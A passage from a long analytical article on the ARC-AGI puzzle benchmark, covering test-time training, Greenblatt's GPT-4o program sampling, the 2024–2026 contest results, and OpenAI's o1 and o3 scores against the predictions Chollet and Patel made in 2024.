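Chollet's figure of 1 or 2% without retraining was a little low, but he was right that retraining made most of the difference. The table also gives Patel some support. With frozen weights, the large model beat the base model even though it was trained on a tenth of the data, so the bigger model made better use of the examples in the prompt. Cole and Osman didn't have the resources to train the large model fully, so the table doesn't show whether combining size with retraining would have worked even better.

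#### Which parts matter

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) at MIT built a similar system and analyzed it more carefully in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on synthetic puzzles and tested it on 80 public evaluation tasks. Retraining the model on each puzzle raised its score from 5% to 29%, by their account. They then changed one part of the method at a time to measure its effect.

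| Change | Fall in puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No rotated, flipped or recoloured copies | 55% |
| Training on single pairs instead of small puzzles | 38% |
| One set of adjustments shared by all the puzzles | 24% |

(These percentages only add up if 29 is the number of tasks solved, not a percentage of the 80.)

Sharing the adjustments hurt, probably because each puzzle has its own rule. In the second row, the model learned much more when it practised inferring a rule from some pairs and applying it to another than when it saw each pair alone. Retraining therefore seems to improve the model's ability to learn from its prompt, rather than simply replace it.

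Retraining and voting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on all 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. Combined with another team's model and program-writing system, the method reached 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's table), close to the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues found for the average worker. But the combined system got only 47.5% on the semi-private set. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and also warn that Llama may have been trained on the public ones.

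Retraining also helps with tasks other than coloured-grid puzzles. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks, retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on ten examples of each task raised its score from 50.5% to 57.8%, without any practice on synthetic tasks first. It helped most with matching brackets and slightly hurt performance on evaluating logical expressions, which takes step-by-step calculation.

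### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write code without changing its weights. He began a few days before Patel recorded the interview, after Patel had discussed ARC with one of Greenblatt's colleagues. The work took about six days and cost around $40,000, mostly in fees to OpenAI. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes roughly these steps for each puzzle.

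1. Show GPT-4o the grids as an image and as text, with lists of the shapes in each grid and of the cells that change between input and output.
2. Give it worked examples of other puzzles, then ask it to reason about the rule, plan a program and write it in Python. Repeat this about 5,000 times.
3. Run every program on the example pairs and pick the 12 whose outputs come closest. Show GPT-4o what those programs produced and ask it to fix them, about 3,000 times in all.
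4. Run the programs that get every example right on the test grid, and submit the three most common answers.

The system solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks and 72% of 100 training tasks that Greenblatt had set aside. With two answers per puzzle, as the rules now require, those scores fall to 48% and 70%. The workers tested by LeGris and colleagues averaged 64.2% and 76.2% with three attempts, so the system came close to them on the easier training tasks but was well behind on the harder evaluation tasks. With only 100 tasks in each sample, either of Greenblatt's scores could easily be several points off.

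Greenblatt first announced this as a record, then added a correction after commenters pointed out that the earlier best method, which scored 34% on the private set, had scored 52% on the public one. When ARC Prize tested his system, its semi-private and public scores were within a percentage point of each other, so GPT-4o was probably not relying on public puzzles from its training data.

#### What more samples would buy

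Each doubling of the number of programs raised the share of puzzles solved by about three percentage points, while revision raised it by about 13. The first drafts alone would have solved 37% of the puzzles, and revision fixed about a fifth of the remaining 63%, which brought the total to 50%.

These two figures are enough for a rough extrapolation. If *b* is the share of puzzles that the first drafts solve, the final score is:

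```
final score = b + 0.2 × (1 − b)
```

A final score of 70% requires *b* to be 62.5%. That is 25.5 points above 37%, which takes 8.5 doublings of the number of programs. Greenblatt used several prompts for his first drafts and estimated that they were equivalent to 4,096 drafts from his best prompt, so 8.5 doublings would bring the total to about 1.5 million programs.

| Final score | First drafts must solve | Doublings | First drafts per puzzle |
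|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (observed) | 37% | – | about 4,100 |
| 70% | 62.5% | 8.5 | 1.5 million |
| 85% | 81.25% | 14.75 | 113 million |

Greenblatt himself estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million programs per puzzle. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues estimated that 85% would take around 100 million per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. The last row is doubtful, because a straight line like this would eventually pass 100%, and Greenblatt expected it to fail within ten more doublings.

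Most of the gain in practice came from improvements that took less compute than generating more first drafts. Greenblatt estimated that getting from 37% to 50% with first drafts alone would take 100,000 drafts per puzzle with his best prompt, or 1.5 million with his first one. He also thought that GPT-4o's poor vision on grids limited the system's performance, apart from any weakness in reasoning.

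### Three claims that can't all be true

Chollet had told Patel that language models don't learn anything on the fly. Greenblatt argued that his result forces a choice between three claims.

1. A system can't solve around half of these puzzles without learning at least a little about each one as it works.
2. Picking a program from about 6,000 candidates doesn't count as learning.
3. Language models never learn anything while they run.

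If all three were true, no part of Greenblatt's system would be learning, and it couldn't have scored 50%. He rejected the third because he thought GPT-4o must learn something from the examples in its prompt. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs wouldn't work. He agreed that the model learns much less well than a person does, since he needed thousands of attempts.

The first claim is weaker than it looks, because the brute-force entries of 2020 together solved 49% of the private set. Greenblatt acknowledged this concern but thought it applied much less to his approach, which tries far fewer programs.

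Chollet could more easily reject the second claim, because he regards program search as a form of machine learning. In a post that a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's article, he wrote that anyone who generates many programs, runs them and keeps those that work is doing program synthesis. He added that the main obstacle is the number of possible programs, and that the best remedy is to use a deep-learning model to direct the search to the right area. By this account, Greenblatt had built a version of the hybrid Chollet had been recommending.

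Picking one program out of 8,000 supplies at most 13 bits of information, because 13 yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. Specifying a five-step program, with each step chosen from 150 operations, takes about 36 bits. Python programs aren't built from a fixed list of operations, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that GPT-4o had already narrowed down the possible programs a great deal before the selection began.

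Knowing what ARC programs tend to look like is probably not enough to explain how it did this. A model relying only on that knowledge would write much the same 8,000 programs for every puzzle, and that one collection would have to include solutions to half of the puzzles. This is unlikely because each puzzle has its own rule.

The revision step is better evidence. Having GPT-4o revise its programs after being shown what they got wrong gained 13 points, while Greenblatt's trend line implies that spending those 3,000 attempts on new programs would have gained two or three. The weights didn't change, so GPT-4o must have used information about each puzzle in its prompt. That is a modest kind of learning, and Greenblatt seems right that the third claim is false.

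#### Who gets the credit

Greenblatt was unimpressed by the argument that his system was a hybrid. He thought that if adding a Python interpreter is enough to make a system "neurosymbolic", the usual word for such hybrids, then the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary is not very interesting. People also write better software when they can run it, but that doesn't mean they can't program. Another commenter replied that the claim about neurosymbolic methods is still meaningful, because it would be disproved if a language model did well on ARC without an interpreter.

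Chollet's reply supports his research programme better than it supports what he told Patel about language models. GPT-4o did build new programs on the fly, at least occasionally, though it needed the interpreter to identify the correct ones. The system is also a version of his hybrid that relies more on the network. He had imagined a search that uses a network at each step, whereas GPT-4o writes whole programs and the search around it is very simple.

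Other commenters gave most of the credit to Greenblatt, who had studied the puzzles and designed the prompts and the procedure. He replied that an engineer who relies on schooling and design software is still doing the engineering. Chollet's formula can be used to divide the credit. Greenblatt's prompts contain general advice about ARC and count as priors, but he wrote them before seeing how the system would do on the 100 test puzzles, and he didn't tell GPT-4o the rules of any of those puzzles.

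### The results of the 2024 contest

By November 2024, teams using all of these methods had scores on one of the hidden sets.

| Entry | Method | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI, Cole's team | retraining on each puzzle | private | 55.5% |
| Jeremy Berman | evolving programs | semi-private | 53.6% |
| the ARChitects | retraining on each puzzle | private | 53.5% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | retraining plus program writing | semi-private | 47.5% |
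| Greenblatt | sampling and revising programs | semi-private | 43% |
| Agnis Liukis | brute-force search | private | 40% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary prompting | semi-private | 5% |

Nobody reached 85%. MindsAI had the highest score but didn't release its code, so first place went to the ARChitects. (Cole and Osman give their best score as 58%, though Chollet and colleagues report 55.5% for the contest itself.)

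Berman took Greenblatt's idea of revision further. In posts cited by *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), he credits his first record to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and "evolutionary test-time compute". The system generates many Python programs, checks them against the examples, and uses the errors to write new ones, until one program gets every example right. For a later record, Berman replaced the programs with instructions in plain English. A language model has to carry out these instructions, so the system relies less on the interpreter that Chollet had regarded as the symbolic half.

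Entries on the semi-private leaderboard could spend about a thousand times as much on computing as those in the main contest, yet the top scores were nearly equal. Chollet and his colleagues took this as a sign that better algorithms matter more than massive computing power. They also found that writing programs and predicting answers directly tend to solve different puzzles, so the best entries did both. Guiding a search with deep learning fell some way short of the improvement Chollet had promised Patel. He and his colleagues conceded that it had not yet clearly beaten brute force, since both approaches scored in the 40s with similar amounts of computing.

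According to their report, no model with frozen weights had scored above 11% by predicting grids directly. Cole and Osman's table now lists one at 18%, the large model with voting. That is still far below 55.5%, which supports Chollet's diagnosis that the models of 2024 lacked a way to adapt. But one person raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to about 43% in only six days, which looks more like the "relatively straightforward" addition that Patel's friends had in mind. Getting from there to 85% was clearly harder.

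### Adapting to a puzzle or preparing for it

Chollet did not object to a code interpreter, since he considered running and checking programs a legitimate part of program synthesis. But he told Patel that he objected to training on millions of similar puzzles, some of which might overlap with the hidden ones.

Cole's system prepares in this way and then adapts to each new puzzle. Other leading teams did the same in 2024. Chollet and colleagues mention a public collection of 400,000 ARC-like puzzles, and a program by Michael Hodel that produces endless new examples for each of the 400 training tasks. MindsAI also trained on the public evaluation set. Most of the top systems in the contest Chollet helped to run had therefore prepared in the way he warned about.

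Cole and Osman's fully trained model scored only 5% before any retraining or voting, but adaptation worked much better after a lot of preparation. They call the artificial puzzles "indispensable" for the best results, arguing that the model learns core knowledge from them, along with general habits such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every example. They might say that a model has to get these habits from somewhere, while a child already has them. Their scores can't show how much of the benefit comes from these habits and how much from overlap with the hidden puzzles.

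Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built a system called CompressARC that shows what adaptation can do without earlier training. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network of only 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone. The system searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, following the same principle that Chollet used to explain grokking, and uses that description to fill in the missing grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card.

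CompressARC had no practice puzzles, so overlap with them can't explain that score. The designers did build some knowledge into the network's structure, as icecuber did with his list of operations. The result also doesn't fit well with Chollet's contrast between the two kinds of learning. CompressARC uses only gradient descent, with no search through programs. Chollet said gradient descent needs densely packed data, yet CompressARC learns a rule from a few examples in a fifth of cases.

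### Newer solvers

The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a limit of 12 hours on four newer graphics processors for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won with 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per puzzle. It built on the ARChitects' system from the year before, using a 4-billion-parameter model, a large amount of synthetic data and retraining on each puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

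NVIDIA's model outperformed many far larger and more expensive ones, as the company said, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. A company called Poetiq then raised Gemini's score to 54%, at about $31 per puzzle, by adding a procedure that repeatedly checks and revises its answers, much as Greenblatt had done with GPT-4o.

Much smaller networks have also done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and no language pretraining. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses them to improve the draft. It scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Patel had suggested that models were doing badly because they were still far smaller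 than a brain, but size isn't the main requirement for puzzles like these, since this model is about a thirtieth the size of Cole's 2024 model.

AlexNot, at the other extreme, searches for programs without any neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it evolves a population of programs and favours those that compress the examples best. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solves 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent.

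Case and Danger compare this with MindsAI's third place in 2025, but MindsAI earned its score on the private set, whereas developers can study the public puzzles. They also ran AlexNot together with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC's 24.03% came from the private set, while the leaderboard uses the semi-private set during a contest, so AlexNot may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the result fits the 2024 finding that neural networks and program search solve different puzzles. The combination isn't quite what Chollet proposed, because the two systems work side by side and neither guides the other. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) comes closer, with a solver that uses neural intuitions to help build its programs.

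The 2026 contest is the last to use ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize says in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that the top score will win the grand prize this time. It will announce the results on 4 December. ARC Prize has already awarded a first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3, the newer benchmark of interactive games, to Tufa Labs, where Cole and Osman did their work. It describes the winning entry as a small language model that plays the games by writing and running code. In 2025, Cole and Osman had reported that their model did better at predicting grids directly than at writing programs.

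## The o1 and o3 scores and what each side had predicted

On 12 September 2024, three months after the interview, OpenAI released o1-preview, which solved 18% of the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. On 20 December the company announced o3, and an early version called o3-preview solved 75.7% of the same set at one setting and 87.5% at another. Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. o3-preview passed that mark in about six months, but he thought it worked quite differently from earlier language models. OpenAI had also trained it on some of the public puzzles.

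### How a reasoning model learns

o1 and o3 are reasoning models. Each starts as a language model that has learned to predict text, then goes through further training by reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a computer scores the result, and the training makes chains like the successful ones more likely.

OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 learned to break difficult steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes, and try another approach when the first wasn't working. Its score on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US maths olympiad, rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the computing power used for training or answering. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the chains of thought. It also hid the raw chains from users and showed them a summary instead.

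The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, which it published in January 2025. According to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), R1's training included chains of thought labelled by human experts, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone.

Stanford CS224R (2026), a university course on reinforcement learning, describes how R1-Zero was trained. R1-Zero writes 16 answers to each training question, and the training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers are right and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25. The four right answers score 0.75 above the average, so the training makes them more likely, while the other twelve score 0.25 below it and become less likely. As R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training, its answers got longer.

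Once trained, a reasoning model produces one token at a time with frozen weights, like any other language model. It can use more computing on a question by writing a longer chain of thought, or by making several separate attempts, after which some procedure picks one of the answers. OpenAI tried the second method with o1 on the AIME. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per question. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

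### The scores

ARC Prize tested the OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1 as they came out. The tokens and costs below are for the semi-private set, and a dash marks a figure missing from ARC Prize's reports.

| Model | Attempts per puzzle | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 5% | 9% | – | – |
| o1-preview | 1 | 18% | 21% | – | – |
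| o1, low effort | – | 20.5% | – | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | – | 31% | – | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | – | 35% | – | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3-preview, high compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |
| o3 of April 2025, low effort | – | 41% | – | – | – |
| o3 of April 2025, medium effort | – | 53% | – | – | – |

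The first of these reasoning models, o1-preview, did only slightly better than the best ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the two scored the same on the public set and that o1-preview was four points ahead on the semi-private one, but it took 4.2 minutes per puzzle while Claude took 0.3. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero scored slightly lower than o1-preview, at 15.8% and 14%.

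The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different model from o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed several differences: the released model can take images as input, OpenAI had tuned it for use in products, and users could not give it as much computing power as o3-preview had used. At medium effort it returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort it answered only 37, of which 82% were right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to easier puzzles first. ARC Prize gave this model's costs only for the harder ARC-AGI-2, where medium effort cost $2.52 per puzzle.

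ARC Prize's dollar figures for o3-preview are harder to use, because it has changed the price per token twice without rerunning the tests. The table above uses the original price of $60 per million tokens, which was o1's. ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's, $80, in December 2025. The second time, it seems to have missed the six-attempt run on the public set, which it still lists at $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted the original figure, $6,677, on his blog on the day of the announcement.

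The choice of price affects whether o3-preview qualified for the public leaderboard. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes a rule that allowed $10,000 for the 500 puzzles in the two sets. Together, the two six-attempt runs cost about $8,700 at the first price but would cost about $11,600 at the current one. Token counts are a better guide because they haven't changed. At any of these prices, o3-preview cost more per puzzle than people, whom ARC Prize had paid about $5.

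### More attempts of the same length

The high-compute run used about 170 times as many tokens as the low-compute one (ARC Prize gives 172). The token counts show that the model did not think about each puzzle for much longer.

```
Low compute:    33.5 million tokens ÷ (100 puzzles × 6 attempts)      ≈ 56,000
High compute:    5.7 billion tokens ÷ (100 puzzles × 1,024 attempts)  ≈ 56,000
```

The average attempt was the same length in both runs, so the extra computing went into more attempts, which raised the score by 11.8 points. Going from six attempts to 1,024 takes about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling when he had GPT-4o write programs, though he started from a lower score, which left more puzzles to solve.

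This calculation works only for the semi-private set. On the public set, it gives about 46,000 tokens per attempt at low compute and 23,000 at high compute. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. The attempts may have been shorter, or there may have been fewer of them than listed in the table.

ARC Prize also doesn't say how OpenAI turned 1,024 attempts into an answer. Lambert thinks OpenAI probably chose the most common answer. He cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, works this way.

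A hypothetical example shows how voting could help. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in one attempt out of five, and no single wrong answer comes up more than once in twenty attempts. With six attempts, the right answer has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing at least twice, so it often won't stand out. With 1,024, it will appear about 205 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 51 times, so a vote will almost always select the right answer. But if the model makes two particular mistakes, each more often than it gets the puzzle right, those mistakes will win the vote, and more attempts will make this more certain.

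If OpenAI used a vote, the extra attempts mostly made o3-preview more reliable on puzzles it could already solve some of the time. According to the Stanford course, the benefit of voting levelled off before 100 attempts in earlier work on maths problems. Most of the 11.8 points may therefore have come from the first hundred or so attempts, unless OpenAI had a better way to choose an answer, like the scoring function it used for o1.

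Voting explains much less of the improvement over o1. o3-preview scored 75.7% with only six attempts, more than twice o1's best score in the table. Knoop's list, which Lambert reproduces, puts o1 pro at about 50%, so voting probably helps o1 a lot too. Each of o3-preview's attempts was also about two and a half times as long as o1's average total at high effort. The rest of the improvement presumably came from better training or a better underlying model, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these causes.

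### The 300 practice puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. ARC Prize later described this as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include evaluation puzzles, but the earlier wording is more specific. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" in its chart, and some readers took this to mean that OpenAI had made a special version for the test. OpenAI staff replied that the model was just o3, and that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data.

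They didn't say what kind of training it was. In *o3*, a LessWrong discussion that began on the day of the announcement, several people tried to work this out from what OpenAI's staff had written but could not agree. The kind of training could matter quite a lot. If OpenAI had just mixed the puzzles into the text that the model learned to predict, the puzzles would have had little influence among so much other material. With reinforcement learning, the model might have tried each puzzle many times and learned what sort of reasoning works on ARC.

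The training set exists for practice, and every serious contestant had used it. In June, Chollet had agreed with Patel that contestants would need to fine-tune language models to think in ARC's terms, adding that "surely you don't need tens of millions of tasks to do this." By that standard, 300 tasks is a modest number. Chollet wrote in December that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not also generated artificial ARC puzzles.

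Training on ARC-like puzzles alone also doesn't make a model score well on ARC. Cole and Osman trained a model on a very large number of them, and it scored 5% with frozen weights and no voting. Their model was far smaller than o3-preview, so this is only a rough comparison.

The best evidence comes from the o3 released in April 2025. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC, yet the model solved 53% of the semi-private puzzles at medium effort. As ARC Prize points out, o3 had probably seen public puzzles in training, but GPT-4o had the same opportunity and scored 5%. It is unclear how much, if any, of the 23-point gap between the released o3 and o3-preview's low-compute run came from training on the 300 puzzles, because the two models also differ in other ways. Testing o3-preview without the ARC training would have made this clearer, but ARC Prize had not done so.

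A more serious suspicion is that OpenAI had already seen the test. ARC Prize had sent the semi-private puzzles to OpenAI's computers when it tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the company might have trained on them, though he had no evidence. Melanie Mitchell, who had earlier helped compare GPT-4 with people on ARC-style puzzles, explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the entirely private set could not settle the question because o3 runs only on OpenAI's servers and the contest allows no internet access.

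A high score on ARC-AGI-1, such as o3-preview's 75.7%, is not proof of a very general ability, because a collection of specialized programs can also get one. According to ARC Prize, by December 2024 a large combination of contest entries could reach 81% on the private set, although each entry had run on very limited hardware. Still, o3-preview is a single model, and most of the entries were built solely for these puzzles.

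### Two explanations of o3

In the post that announced the scores, Chollet guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought for each puzzle, while a second model evaluates how promising they are. He compared this to Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepMind's AlphaZero uses to play chess and Go. AlphaZero builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and mostly explores the branches that look best so far. For o3, the branches would be steps of reasoning.

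This would make o3 something like the hybrid that Chollet had recommended in June, with a chain of thought as the program and a language model guiding the search for it. He named two differences. First, o3's programs are in plain English, so a language model has to carry them out and another model has to judge them, whereas a computer can run a Python program and check its output. Second, he thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, so it could not teach itself to reason as AlphaZero had taught itself chess.

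OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up this training. His colleague Jason Wei pointed out that o3 had come only three months after o1.

Chollet's main evidence was the cost of each puzzle, which could take tens of millions of tokens. He argued that the model used so many because it had to explore an enormous number of paths and backtrack from many of them. Lambert estimated from the prices that o3-preview used about 80 million tokens per puzzle, far too many for one chain of thought. But when he divided by 1,024 attempts, he got 78,000, which he considered a reasonable length for a single chain. The token counts that ARC Prize published give 56,000 per attempt. Lambert concluded that the simplest explanation was o1's method on a larger scale, possibly with a bigger language model underneath,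 and that only hearsay supported the idea of a tree search.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had made the same inference as Chollet, writing that o3 "definitely generates that tree" because a single chain could not use thousands of dollars of computing. The commenter corrected himself after hearing a rumour that OpenAI had generated a thousand separate chains for each puzzle and taken the most common answer.

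The token counts remove the reason Chollet gave for believing that o3 ran a search. They don't rule one out, because each 56,000-token attempt could contain several branches, most of which the system discards. But the simpler explanation, without a search, is more likely. OpenAI's researchers knew what they had built, although McAleese used the word "just" about o1 and said less about o3. Chollet also said he was speculating.

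*o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests how both descriptions might be partly right. It argues that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, but that reinforcement learning has made it better at searching within its chain of thought. On an ARC puzzle, such a model could write down a possible rule, test it on the first example, notice a wrong cell, and try another rule. This is a search for a program in the ordinary sense. The model can also do some of the checking that Chollet thought it lacked, because the prompt includes the example outputs, though it may make mistakes when it applies the rule.

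That is still quite different from Chollet's proposal, in which neural networks only guided a separate search program. If OpenAI's account is right, the network does the whole task itself, and it learned how by being rewarded for correct answers.

R1-Zero soon provided a counterexample to his point about human-labelled reasoning. It used no such labels, yet scored within two points of R1. Knoop took this result seriously in his January analysis and predicted that a larger system of the same kind could beat ARC-AGI-1 without labels. He still listed o3-preview as using search, but acknowledged that he was speculating because of OpenAI's secrecy.

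How o3 works also affects whether it counts as evidence about language models. After reading Chollet's account, Willison was "not sure" that o1 and o3 still counted as language models, because they seemed to do much more than predict the next token. His doubt is reasonable if o3 has a separate search process and an evaluator, but if it is one network that writes a long answer, repeated several times, it is as much a language model as GPT-4o.

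### From "memorize the reasoning" to a breakthrough

When ARC Prize tested o1-preview in September, it wrote that chains of thought let a model combine pieces of programs it has learned, which "genuinely unlocks greater generalization". But the model scored only 18% on ARC, despite doing very well in difficult maths and programming contests. ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had trained it on a large number of artificial chains of thought, and that it did well when a problem called for familiar reasoning. On this account, o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, but was still a curve fitted to its training data and would continue to struggle with problems that needed entirely new reasoning.

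In December, Chollet gave a very different verdict, calling o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and saying that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI can do. He wrote that adapting to something new takes both knowledge and the ability to recombine it into a new program. Language models had long lacked the second, he wrote, but "the o series of models fixes that."

Three months earlier, ARC Prize had described o1, another model in the o series, as memorizing its reasoning. The full version of o1 scored at most 35%. OpenAI had published nothing in the meantime to show that o3 worked on a different principle, and its researchers said it didn't, so the main change was the higher score.

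ARC Prize may have been too harsh in September, and o1 may already have been recombining what it knew, though not very well. It is also possible that Chollet was too generous in December and that o3 had just memorized more reasoning. These explanations are hard to tell apart from a score alone because they differ so little. A model that has memorized many small steps of reasoning and can join them in a new order already meets Chollet's June definition of program synthesis.

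This seems more like a matter of degree. o1's score rose from 20.5% to 35% as it wrote longer chains of thought, and o3-preview, which had more training and wrote even longer chains, scored much higher. That resembles the spectrum of generality Patel had defended, with the important difference that the models improved through reinforcement learning rather than more pre-training.

Chollet's lesson about scaling was that "architecture is everything". He argued that nobody could have got these results by using more computing power on GPT-4. Knoop's list supports him on that point, with scores of 0% for GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. But "architecture" is an odd word for what changed, at least in R1-Zero, the one case outsiders can examine. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by further training V3, its existing language model, so the new idea was in the training.

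### The predictions from June 2024

**Chollet doubted that a language model would score 80% within a year, though he said that it might happen.** He was wrong. In six months, o3-preview reached 87.5% on the semi-private set, and it scored 82.8% on the public evaluation set with only six attempts per puzzle. Chollet had not set a limit on cost, so the high-compute run counts despite its price. He could say that o3-preview wasn't a language model, but the better evidence suggests that it was. He has a stronger defence if the prediction covers only models that people could use. In April 2025, the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested was o3 at medium effort, with 53%.

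**He also wanted the model not to have trained on anything meant to anticipate the test.** Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether o3-preview met this condition. It trained on 300 public ARC puzzles, which is some preparation, but far less than the hundreds of millions of generated puzzles he had described as cheating. The released o3 came closer to meeting the condition but scored well below 80%.

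Chollet had told Patel that a model that reached 80% would "quite possibly" put the field on track for AGI. In December he wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with 1,024 attempts, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation set. One of the puzzles it missed, which Willison found easy, only required drawing lines between blue squares and turning blue any rectangle that a line crossed. Chollet's two statements are consistent, because Patel had asked about the path to AGI, and Chollet had already said in June that a system could solve ARC and still not be AGI.

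**Deliberate reasoning arrived much sooner than Chollet's view suggested.** He had called it "very hard and unobvious", while Patel's friends thought it would be fairly simple to add. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after the podcast, so the company must have already been working on it when Chollet spoke. The idea wasn't especially obscure either, since Chollet himself noted in December that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at similar research in June 2023.

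It is harder to say how difficult this was for OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knows how many other approaches it tried first. DeepSeek's method looks simple now that it is written down, but so do many ideas that took years to find. Chollet could also argue that the hard part is still missing, but that would be hard to reconcile with his own statement that o3 fixes "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm".

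**Knoop expected ARC to take years.** He was right about the first year of the contest he was announcing, as no team reached 85% on the private set in 2024. The next year's contest moved on to ARC-AGI-2. But he was wrong within six months about the puzzles themselves, when closed models and unlimited computing were allowed. He had considered a result like this, telling Patel that a closed model scoring above 50% would probably change the organisers' minds and that they might then give contestants more computing. The 2025 contest did provide newer and more powerful processors.

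o3-preview solved most of the puzzles even though it received the grids only as text. Patel had wondered whether the text format explained the low scores, but this result showed that it didn't, and that Chollet was right that the difficulty was elsewhere.

Patel did better when he asked why ARC scores should not rise suddenly, as scores on other benchmarks had. Chollet called that an empirical question. ARC scores then went from 5% to 87.5% in about half a year, much as Patel had suggested. But his example was a graph of scores rising as developers used more computing power to train their models, and the sudden rise on ARC came with a new kind of training.

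**Patel's friends predicted that reinforcement learning on reasoning would supply what was missing.** In June, Patel described a setup that rewards a model for continuing along chains of reasoning that turn out to be correct, and said his friends expected it within a couple of years. DeepSeek's published method does almost exactly this, and OpenAI describes o1's training in similar terms. Of all that month's statements, this forecast held up best, though the method arrived sooner than they had predicted.

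However, they also wanted models to think over new material and then store what they had learned in their weights. Nothing published about o1 or o3 suggests that either model does this when it answers a question. Each starts the next puzzle with the same weights, however many it has just solved. A score on ARC's coloured grids also can't confirm their larger forecast of AGI within a couple of years.

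## Whether the ability carries over to new puzzles

o3-preview's score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 did not show how well it would do on other kinds of puzzles. The model may have worked out the rules the puzzles' designers had in mind. It may also have used cruder rules that happened to give the right grids, tried a huge number of possibilities, or practised so much on coloured grids that little about them was new. A model that finds general rules should keep most of its ability when the puzzles change, while one that relies on practice should lose much of it.

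Some researchers have studied models' mistakes and explanations to distinguish memorization from generalization. ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice since the interview. Each time, the best models scored near zero at first, but later models caught up quickly.

### Large grids

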